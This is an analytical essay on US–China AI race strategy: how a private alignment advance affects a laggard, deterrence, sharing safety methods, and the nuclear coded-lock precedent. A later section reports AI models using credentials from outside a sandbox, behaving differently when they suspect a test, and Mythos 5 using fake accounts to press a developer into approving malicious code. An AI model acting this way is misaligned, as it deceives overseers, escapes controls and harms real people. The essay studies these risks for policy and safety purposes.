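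The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.30, enough to reduce a 50% chance to about 43%. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out what participants had done in the first round. For participants who had just played unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler analysis that does not separate these situations also links being ahead to more unsafe play.

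Neither of the paper's two main preregistered predictions held up, so these patterns come from exploring the data afterwards. In the planned regression, the effect of the rival's last move was only 0.28 and narrowly missed significance. The game also had no shared disaster, and neither player had safer technology. The game is therefore weak evidence about a private alignment advance. At most, it suggests that a leader's visible recklessness may provoke a laggard more than the size of its lead does.

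### What remains once the leader has solved alignment

People who want the United States to win the AI race have a good reason to care about alignment. *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, compares a misaligned advanced AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. The group argued that it would not matter if China built such a system first, because the system would weaken whoever built it.

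This goes too far, since an AI that escaped control in China could harm Americans too, and companies already profit from models they cannot fully align. But the central point, that a state gets more power from an AI that obeys it, is sound. The group used this point to argue for safety rules at home, but it also gives Beijing a reason to worry when an American company announces a breakthrough in alignment.

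In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is self-defeating even if alignment is solved. Solving alignment removes only one of the three dangers they describe, loss of control. Rivals may still attack before the system is finished, and if it is finished, the few people who control it could overthrow their own country's constitution.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. They might not know how far the project has got, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or they might believe that they can win the race themselves, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. A leader that has already solved alignment needs less of that time, so a close race would harm it less than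 Katzke and Futerman suppose, though it could still lose.

They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints these last two values the other way round, but the argument works only with them in this order.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

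Solving alignment makes racing alone more attractive. If the value of racing alone rises from 2 to 9, the leader will hold back only if it sees a better than 50% chance that the rival will too. If the value rises to 10 or more, the leader is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. The case for mutual restraint then depends on whether war and concentrated power are bad enough to keep that value low.

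In another of their examples, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, because the 10% risk of losing control is smaller than the 20% risk of Chinese dominance. If the risk of losing control were 30%, it would wait.

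*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to respond to a bid for dominance with spying, then covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and if necessary strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Since they consider a controlled system as threatening as an uncontrolled one, announcing that it has solved alignment would not protect a leader from attack. In the worked example, the announcement would make an attack more attractive.

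They also doubt that anyone can solve alignment permanently. If AI systems design their own successors, new problems will keep appearing, and the human inspection needed to catch them would greatly slow the process. They would like the standoff to end in slow, jointly supervised development, with the benefits divided by negotiation.

Delaney breaks the deterrence argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the ones before it hold. The first is that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%). The second is that China will then attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that deterrence works as described.

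Solving alignment would probably change these numbers, although Delaney does not estimate by how much. China would have less reason to fear an American accident but more reason to expect the United States to go ahead. The United States would also find it harder to back down. Delaney observes that an American government could present a retreat as caution about its own AI, but solving alignment would remove that excuse. Deterrence could then fail in the worst way, because China would be more willing to attack and the United States less willing to yield.

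A forced slowdown would also be worth less. Delaney judges it partly by how much the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment. If the leader has already solved alignment, the slowdown's remaining benefit is a future the two powers share instead of one the United States dominates, and many Americans would not risk a nuclear war for that.

Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, rejects the threats altogether in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and neither would have a clear threshold for when to strike. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would give one country absolute dominance.

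If he is right, a private alignment method is one advantage among many, and a lagging rival has time to respond. But alignment could be an exception. A leader that trusted its systems completely could let them do AI research without waiting for human checks, which would speed up its progress in many fields at once.

Any argument that the laggard has nothing to fear may be weakest on perceptions, which Mazarr accepts matter at least as much as reality. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

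### Whether a secure leader can reassure the laggard

A leader with a secure lead can test its systems for longer or open talks without losing its place. A good alignment method makes the lead more secure because an accident is less likely to end it. In the worked example, the laggard is better off than before the advance if the leader keeps its chance of deploying at 20%.

A leader that slows down can still win, though. If the chance of deployment is 20% each year, it adds up to 67% over five years, and the laggard's expected loss over that time is 0.42. The laggard gains time to catch up, but if it can't, the delay only postpones its loss. The laggard is also alarmed partly because the lead is secure. Hope of winning gives it a reason to keep racing peacefully, and if it loses that hope, it has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

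To reassure the laggard, the leader has to make defeat less harmful. How much less depends on the leader's aim. If the leader deploys with a probability of 90%, the harm from defeat would have to fall from 0.6 to about 0.13 to leave the laggard no worse off than before the advance, which would require a great deal of trust. But reducing the harm to about 0.53 is enough to make the rushed deployment a bad gamble, and reducing it to about 0.41 is enough to make the attack not worthwhile. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent the most dangerous reactions even if the laggard were still worse off than before the advance.

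Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, share more information about their own, and show restraint in using new capabilities. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The promise not to attack is also easier for the leader to make, since the laggard has more reason to strike first. Tan recommends sharing the prize, which addresses the laggard's fear more directly because it would lose less by coming second.

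Any such promise has to hold after the leader has won. Delaney finds it hard to imagine what the United States could say or do in advance that would bind it once it dominated everyone else, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. Self-interest might still restrain it. Subduing China could divert resources from rapid growth at home and sacrifice trade, and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons would threaten American cities.

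Delaney also suggests building the promise into the AI itself. The United States could write into its models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build an AI without this rule. This is one way better alignment could directly reassure a laggard, because only a system that reliably follows its specification could hold its owner to the promise. However, the system would have to follow these rules even if a later president ordered it not to, and Delaney doubts that the United States would bind itself to that extent. China would also need proof that the models in use follow the published rules.

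The leader could instead offer the laggard the alignment method. A rushed deployment by the laggard would then be less likely to end in disaster, but the laggard would also have less reason to hold back.

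## What happens when rivals share safety advances

A leader that gives its rival an alignment method makes the rival less afraid of defeat and itself more so. In the worked example, a shared disaster costs each side 1 and defeat costs 0.6, and the leader's private method has cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 5% per deployment. Suppose that the leader now shares the method, while the chance that somebody deploys stays at 90%. Each side expects to lose

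*d* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *e*)

This is the earlier formula for the laggard's loss, except that *d* is now the chance that either side deploys and *r* is the chance that the rival deploys first.

| Who has the method | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected loss | Laggard's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.56 |
| Both, each equally likely to deploy first | 0.045 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
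| Both, laggard has a 10% chance of being first | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The two losses add up to about 0.60 in every row. Sharing moves the danger of defeat from the laggard to the leader, and it doesn't lower the chance of disaster unless it also changes what the laggard does. It may well do so, because a laggard with an expected loss of 0.30 no longer gains from an attack that would raise that loss to 0.40. The laggard also has no reason to rush out a system with a 50% risk of disaster when it can build one with a 5% risk.

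The last row describes a laggard that has the method but too few chips to compete. Its loss barely falls, and it would still rather attack. In this example, sharing removes the reason to attack only if it gives the laggard at least a 31% chance of deploying first.

Leaders resist sharing because it raises their own expected loss almost sevenfold, from 0.045 to 0.30. Sharing leaves the leader worse off if the laggard would otherwise have done nothing. But if the laggard would otherwise rush, with a 50% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of victory, the leader expects to lose 0.74 by not sharing. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees more than a 37% chance of such a rush. If the leader fears only an attack that would lose it 0.40, the chance has to be above 72%. A government that trusts its defences will probably put both chances below these thresholds.

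Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make a rival prefer the status quo to an attack. The example supports his claim, but only if the reward is large.

Sharing a safety method can lead rivals to deploy sooner. Suppose that two equal rivals value winning no more than a lasting stalemate. While both lack the method, the risk of disaster is 50%, and each should hold back if it sees at least a 23% chance that the other will too. Once both have the method, the risk is 5%, and each should hold back only if it is at least 85% sure that the other will. Rivals who trust each other moderately would therefore stop waiting and try to deploy first.

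### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its own forces and its NATO allies, and some officials doubted that the president really controlled them. After reading a memorandum by the military chiefs, one official, Pender, felt that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", according to documents reposted by OpEdNews. FAS's *NSAM List*, a catalogue of national security orders, includes a memorandum the Kennedy administration issued in April 1961 on securing these weapons against unauthorized use.

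A year later Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed what locks could achieve. His paper accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) and gives four possible aims, each harder than the last:

1. Stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle.
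4. Make a weapon useless to anyone who seizes it.

Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against an individual and to deter unauthorized use by troops. Protecting a seized weapon would take more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get a simple electromechanical lock that opened to a preset number. Some bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner priced five programmes, from $2.9 million for the most urgent weapons to $23.4 million for everything assigned to NATO in the European theatre. Kennedy chose the largest on June 6, 1962, which would take until August 1964 to complete. The National Security Council issued *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* in March 1963.

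The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan, hoping that Moscow would take similar precautions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It gives two reasons why this was possible, drawing on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Both sides clearly gained from preventing an accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons.

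The locks did not stay simple. Wiesner had already recommended building an electronic lock into the circuitry of every future weapon. Explaining such a lock in detail would also reveal part of the warhead's design.

In the 1990s, the United States turned down a Chinese request for the lock technology. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration considered giving it to Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the administration had spent almost $100 million on helping to secure Pakistan's weapons, including training and equipment, but had withheld the locks because of legal restrictions. The Pakistanis were also wary of American locks, suspecting that they might contain a secret switch for disabling Pakistan's warheads.

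A country can share the idea of a safety device more easily than the device itself. A rival that builds its own version learns nothing about the other side's weapons and has no reason to fear that the other side hid a switch in it. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risk, now similarly promotes independent reviews in each nuclear-armed state of whether its weapons and related systems are safe, secure and reliable. It has discussed such reviews in Beijing. A state can adopt the practice without showing anyone else what its review found.

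### Whether the locks made forward deployment easier

A lock that makes a weapon safer may encourage a government to station the weapon closer to the enemy or give it to more allies, which would be risk compensation. In that case, the Soviet Union would have had reason to regret that American weapons had locks.

There is some evidence that locks on nuclear weapons made it easier for the United States to station them with allies. Kennedy's order to install locks covered weapons not yet sent to NATO commands as well as those already there. On the day of the 1961 memorandum about unauthorized use, the administration issued another on deploying missiles to Turkey. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disagreed with the administration about who had custody of the weapons in Europe, and officials debated whether locks would settle the matter. A lock that satisfied the committee would have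 removed an obstacle to leaving weapons with allied forces.

Wiesner also assured Kennedy that the locks need not make the weapons any less ready to fire in an emergency. The numbers that opened them could be held at any level of command, and the government could release them to the American custodian in the field when needed. That made the locks easier for the military to accept, but their protection was weakest in a crisis, when the government was most likely to release the numbers.

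Other evidence points the other way. The United States sent the weapons to Europe before it had the locks, and the number of weapons there was already rising. Wiesner's programme included no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear missile that troops might carry close to the front, so a lock was not a condition for stationing a weapon in Europe. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were among the first weapons due to get locks, but the United States withdrew them in 1963 as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis.

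Locks were less urgent for weapons at home. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles, which were in silos in the United States, until officials had considered a feasibility report. This order of priorities is consistent with a government trying to secure weapons it had already sent abroad, but also with one that wanted to send more.

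The records therefore show that locks removed an objection to keeping weapons in Europe, but not that they caused the United States to send more. Even if they did, the weapons that would have been there anyway became safer. The United States could also help the Soviet Union build locks without making Soviet weapons more effective, because a lock adds nothing to a bomb's range or explosive power. Few alignment methods could be shared with a rival without also making its AI systems more capable.

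### Which AI safety work rivals can share

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-author AI safety papers with Americans, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments cooperate much less, though in November 2024 they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

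Bucknall and colleagues describe the risks a state takes when it cooperates with a rival on safety research. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weak points in a country's computer networks. It might also let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use. The table summarizes how these risks apply to the four areas they compare.

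| Area | Main dangers | What is easier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Methods developed in the open; checks limited to facts that both sides already know |
| Protocols, including standards for incident reports | States bend the standards to suit their own companies | Common definitions and reporting rules |
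| Infrastructure | A rival uses shared computers or software to build stronger or harmful systems | Software for running safety tests |
| Evaluations | Ways of drawing out a model's full ability spread; tests of hacking skill reveal secrets | Tests for bias and false content; research on making tests reliable |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals little. For verification, they point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspections of AI systems could likewise be limited to measuring what both sides had agreed to reveal.

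Standards for incident reports have to define what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who receives which details. The American proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents would need such rules. Bucknall and colleagues think data on unpublicized incidents may be crucial for estimating risk, but those reports are also the most sensitive. A detailed account of how an agent got out of its test environment would help other developers fix the same weakness, but attackers could exploit it until they do. A brief warning is less dangerous and may be enough to prevent retaliation.

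Shared infrastructure can range from testing software to a large computing centre. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, two programs for evaluating models, reveal little about either country's AI. A jointly owned computing centre is riskier, because a partner could use it to train more capable systems. But the partners could watch each other's use of it, so neither could easily gain a large lead in secret.

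Sharing evaluations of dangerous skills can help a rival build those skills. A good test has to draw out the model's best performance, and the methods for doing so can improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A test also gives anyone trying to build a dangerous skill a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in jointly testing the systems that monitor and control AI models, because this work does not require testing the models themselves.

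These are expert judgements from 2025, not measurements. The decision to cooperate also depends on the benefits, which the paper does not compare across areas. A common definition of an AI incident is easy to share partly because it does little by itself to make any system obey its owner. Methods used in training would do the most to lower a rival's risk of disaster.

### Alignment methods as capability

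The four areas do not include training techniques. Bucknall and colleagues mention one such technique, training on human feedback, as an example of safety work that also improves performance.

The overlap comes from how the technique works. A language model first learns to predict text, so it may answer a request for a supply plan with a list of similar requests. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This teaches the model both to refuse some requests and to do what it is asked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion parameters that had not had this training.

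Armies, like companies, need an AI system to carry out orders, stay within its limits and not invent results. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If a system follows each instruction 80% of the time, it gets through ten steps without a mistake in about 11% of attempts. At 98%, it does so in about 82%. A government that receives a method for this improvement has more reason to deploy its system, because the system becomes less likely to cause an accident and far more useful for planning an operation or breaking into a network.

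One way to tell a safety lock from a capability is to ask whether a rival with no fear of accidents would still want the method. Such a rival would have no use for a coded lock, but it would very much want a training method that makes its models follow instructions. OpenAI's new monitoring is closer to the lock, since it uses extra computing power and does not make the models better at their work.

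Rivals may not adopt the safety methods that are harmless to share. The leader can safely give away a method that costs money or reduces performance and brings no advantage, but a rival that does not fear accidents will not use it. If a method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, the rival will adopt it and become more powerful. Coded locks on nuclear weapons were a fortunate case because they were cheap and did not have to reduce readiness. An alignment method with a very low alignment tax and no military value would be equally easy to share, but no one can count on finding one.

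Harmless methods also do less to reassure the laggard. In the worked example, the laggard's expected loss falls from 0.56 to 0.30 because it gains an even chance of deploying first. A method that only limits damage would leave the laggard's chance of deploying first almost unchanged, unless fear of an accident was all that held it back. Such a method would still make a rushed deployment less dangerous, but the laggard would fear defeat nearly as much as before and might still think an attack worthwhile.

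A leader therefore has to decide what it wants to prevent. If it mainly fears a rival's accident, it can share monitoring tools, ways to shut systems down, and warnings about failures it has seen. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share techniques that stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, if doing so reduces global risk and reveals nothing sensitive. If the leader mainly fears an attack, it has to give up some of its advantage, either by sharing capability or by making defeat less harmful to the rival.

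### When to withhold a safety advance

Stafford and colleagues warn researchers that sharing a small safety advance could backfire through risk compensation. They write that it may sometimes be better to wait until the research has advanced far enough to reduce the risk substantially. They give policymakers a similar warning.

Their model of a race between two states shows how large an advance might have to be to reduce total risk. Both sides face the same risk from full deployment, so any improvement works as if it were shared. The table gives the level to which the risk of full deployment must fall before total risk is below its starting level, assuming governments respond by deploying fully.

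| Risk of full deployment at the start | Milder rivals (enmity 0.3) | Bitter rivals (enmity 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | below about 3.5% | any reduction helps |
| 18% | below about 9% | any reduction helps |
| 15% | any reduction helps | any reduction helps |

For milder rivals who start at 18% risk, an advance that halves the risk is barely enough. If they start at 22%, the leader is waiting and total risk is only about 4%, so the advance would have to make full deployment safer than partial deployment, which causes a disaster 5% of the time. The model does not allow that, so no advance would be enough, however large, unless it also made the less capable version safer. This strengthens the case for working on the safety of less powerful versions.

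The case for withholding safety advances is weakest between bitter rivals, because they are deploying their most dangerous systems anyway. But governments that see each other as bitter rivals are also the least willing to share. A scientist who sent a safety method to a rival country might help humanity and still be accused of treason.

The case for withholding a safety method also depends on shared fear of unsafe AI doing something to restrain both rivals. If Washington and Beijing are already racing, keeping the method secret only leaves one of them with less safe systems. The case for waiting to share it would be stronger if they began to slow down.

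Nobody can yet measure how much an advance lowers the chance of losing control, so nobody knows when one is large enough to share. While researchers wait for better evidence, other states may deploy AI without the method. They may also discover it themselves, and then the delay would have achieved nothing.

Secrecy may also fail. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, cites RAND's finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting themselves against sophisticated state attackers. A state that steals a model but not the method for controlling it would have a powerful system and a high risk of accident. A leader that expects its models to leak therefore has good reason to make sure the safety methods spread at least as quickly.

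Brundage also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. If a safety method is cheap and everyone can use it, companies have less reason to use that exception. He argues for common safety standards, with checks on whether companies and countries follow them, and expects the cost to be trivial compared with what they spend on building more capable AI.

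Stafford and colleagues consider what would happen if hacking made it impossible for great powers to keep secrets from each other. Bitter rivals with equal knowledge would take fewer risks than a leader and a desperate laggard. But states that had been too weak to compete could join the race, and anyone with a temporary advantage would be tempted to use it before it disappeared. A leader that knows its alignment method will soon leak might therefore deploy earlier.

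These dangers suggest that the decision to share should depend on the advance. The leader has little to gain by keeping a method secret if it mostly prevents accidents and rivals are already deploying their systems. There is a case for waiting to share a method that would make an autonomous weapon just reliable enough to field, if fear of mistakes is what keeps governments from fielding it. Many training methods fall between these cases, because the same method can make a dangerous system safer in one country and make a system worth deploying in another.

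In either case, sharing a method lowers the risk of disaster only if the recipient uses it. A coded lock gives no protection while it is open. Similarly, a rival can apply a shared alignment method to the models it shows visitors but not to the ones it gives its army.

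## What rivals can know about each other's alignment

If a government shows its rival one model but uses another, it changes what the rival believes without changing the danger from the model in use. The effect of an alignment advance therefore depends on both whether it works and who trusts it.

### Real alignment and false confidence

The leader's belief determines how readily it deploys, and the laggard's belief determines how much it fears the deployment. In the worked example, where each side loses 1 in a disaster and a defeated side loses 0.6, suppose that the leader's new method either cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 5% per deployment or does nothing. The leader deploys with 90% probability if it trusts the method and 20% if it doesn't.

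| The method | The leader | Chance of disaster | Laggard's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | trusts it | 4.5% | 0.56 |
| works | doubts it | 1% | 0.12 |
| does nothing | trusts it | 45% | 0.72 |
| does nothing | doubts it | 10% | 0.16 |

False confidence is the most dangerous case because the leader has given up its caution while the hazard is as high as ever. The chance of disaster is ten times what the leader thinks it is. If there is more than a 14% chance that a trusted method does nothing, disaster is more likely than if the method had never been invented.

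The laggard may also wrongly doubt a method that works. Suppose the leader trusts the method but the laggard thinks it does nothing. The laggard then expects to lose 0.72 instead of 0.56, because it fears an accident as well as defeat. It would therefore choose an attack that meant a loss of 0.65, which it would reject if it knew the method worked. Real progress doesn't reassure a rival that doubts it, because the leader has become bolder and the rival still expects an accident.

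Proof that the method works would remove most of the fear of an accident but not the fear of defeat. A laggard that considers defeat worse than disaster might prefer to stay unsure whether the method works. With an enmity of 1.2, for example, its expected loss is 0.99 if it thinks the method does nothing and 1.07 if it thinks the method works.

### How well anyone can measure alignment

Developers know the most about their own systems, and Anthropic's latest results look encouraging. In November 2026 the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. One test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the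 sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Such results are good evidence only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

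A model can suspect a test without acting any differently. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the suspicion affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

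Suppose Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5 and behaves well only when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of scenarios, it would break the sandbox rules in about 1.6% of them. That is less than Anthropic measured, so suspicion alone could explain the whole improvement. If suspicion changes its behaviour in only 43% of scenarios, it would break the rules in about 22%, so most of the measured improvement would have to be real. This calculation is rough because the percentages come from different tests and Mythos 5 may have suspected tests too. It can't establish how much of the improvement is real, but it shows that a good score could reflect a great deal of progress or almost none.

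Even the organizations with the best access to AI models have disagreed about whether better behavior reflects better alignment. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Improved training would mean the newer models are better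 aligned, whereas test awareness would make any added trust in them false confidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

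METR's reason for the rating matters more for strategy than the rating itself. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, its successors will be less safe as they grow more capable, which might not be true if the model is safe because it is aligned. A low rating on METR's grounds is therefore no evidence that anyone will be able to control the next generation.

### What a foreign government can see

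Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Officials in Beijing have only the public evidence. They will overrate American control of AI if they take that evidence at face value, but if they dismiss it as propaganda, they will also dismiss any real progress it describes.

Chinese researchers can test Anthropic's public model, Fable, but its safeguards partly hide how the underlying model behaves. They cannot test models that American companies have not released, or those the American military has adapted for its own use. American researchers face the same limits with Chinese models, except when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then examine that model as closely as they like, but not the ones the company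 keeps private.

Rivals can misread even an accurate risk rating. Beijing might take "low risk" to mean that American companies have their models under control and could soon use much stronger ones against China. It would then fear defeat because of a rating that, on METR's reading, reflects how little the models can do. A foreign reader could just as easily mistake a higher rating for a loss of control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, mostly because recent incidents had made the company less confident in its own evidence.

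### When knowing a rival's capability raises the danger

Formal models of AI races mostly leave out doubts about alignment by assuming that everyone knows how much risk a given level of caution carries. They examine what happens when rivals learn about each other's capability or behaviour, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone, so each team can improve its chance of winning by accepting a higher risk of disaster.

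If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is a full unit ahead chooses complete safety, because the second team would gain too little by reducing its own safety.

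If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. But a weak team wins only if the others are even weaker, which limits the harm. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities can be anywhere from 0 to the given maximum.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
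| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In these examples total ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a risk is worth taking. Publishing capabilities adds danger in the first two cases but reduces it in the last, where differences in capability are small compared with what a team gains by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that sharing information could help when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and that secrecy might be better when both are high.

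Their model has no luck in it, since the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. In their version, a state with a lead of *k* wins with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones until *m* reaches about 6. At that level, a lead worth a tenth of the cost of full safety gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead worth half of it gives 95%. Openness is therefore more dangerous than secrecy only when a modest lead is close to settling the race. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners buys little, and even close rivals who can see each other stay careful.

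In some historical cases, what rivals knew about each other's progress affected whether they raced. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were narrowly behind and rushed a launch of their own, which failed in December. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, so none of its rivals raced to match them. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would not succeed in building one, so better information would have removed his reason for supporting a race.

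The missile race of the late 1950s is harder to fit into the scheme. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force came to believe the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private capabilities, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes more risk. But their theory also holds that a state that knows it is far behind will give up. The Americans believed they were far behind, yet they built more missiles, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. A laggard that fears for its survival may race harder even when it believes it is far behind.

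### When seeing restraint makes it possible

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), rivals instead observe whether the other has stopped developing a dangerous technology. Two firms develop it at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends once both have stopped.

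In the paper's main example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a race lasts one unit on average before disaster. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop immediately. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to reach the rival, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for too long before its rival responded. This limit is very lenient, but it tightens as the technology becomes safer. With a hazard of 0.6, it is seven units.

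Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be facing a rival that will never stop. If each sees an 8% chance that the other is rational, the effect of faster news is surprising:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What happens |
|---|---|
| more than 2.3 | both can stop at an agreed moment, but endless racing is possible too |
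| between 0.56 and 2.3 | neither firm ever stops |
| less than 0.56 | a firm may gain by stopping first |

When news about a rival arrives slowly, a firm that breaks an agreement to stop has to race for a long time before it can confirm that its rival kept the agreement. Faster news shortens that wait, so each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmation, and if both do this, neither stops. A firm does better to stop first and count on a quick response only when news is faster still.

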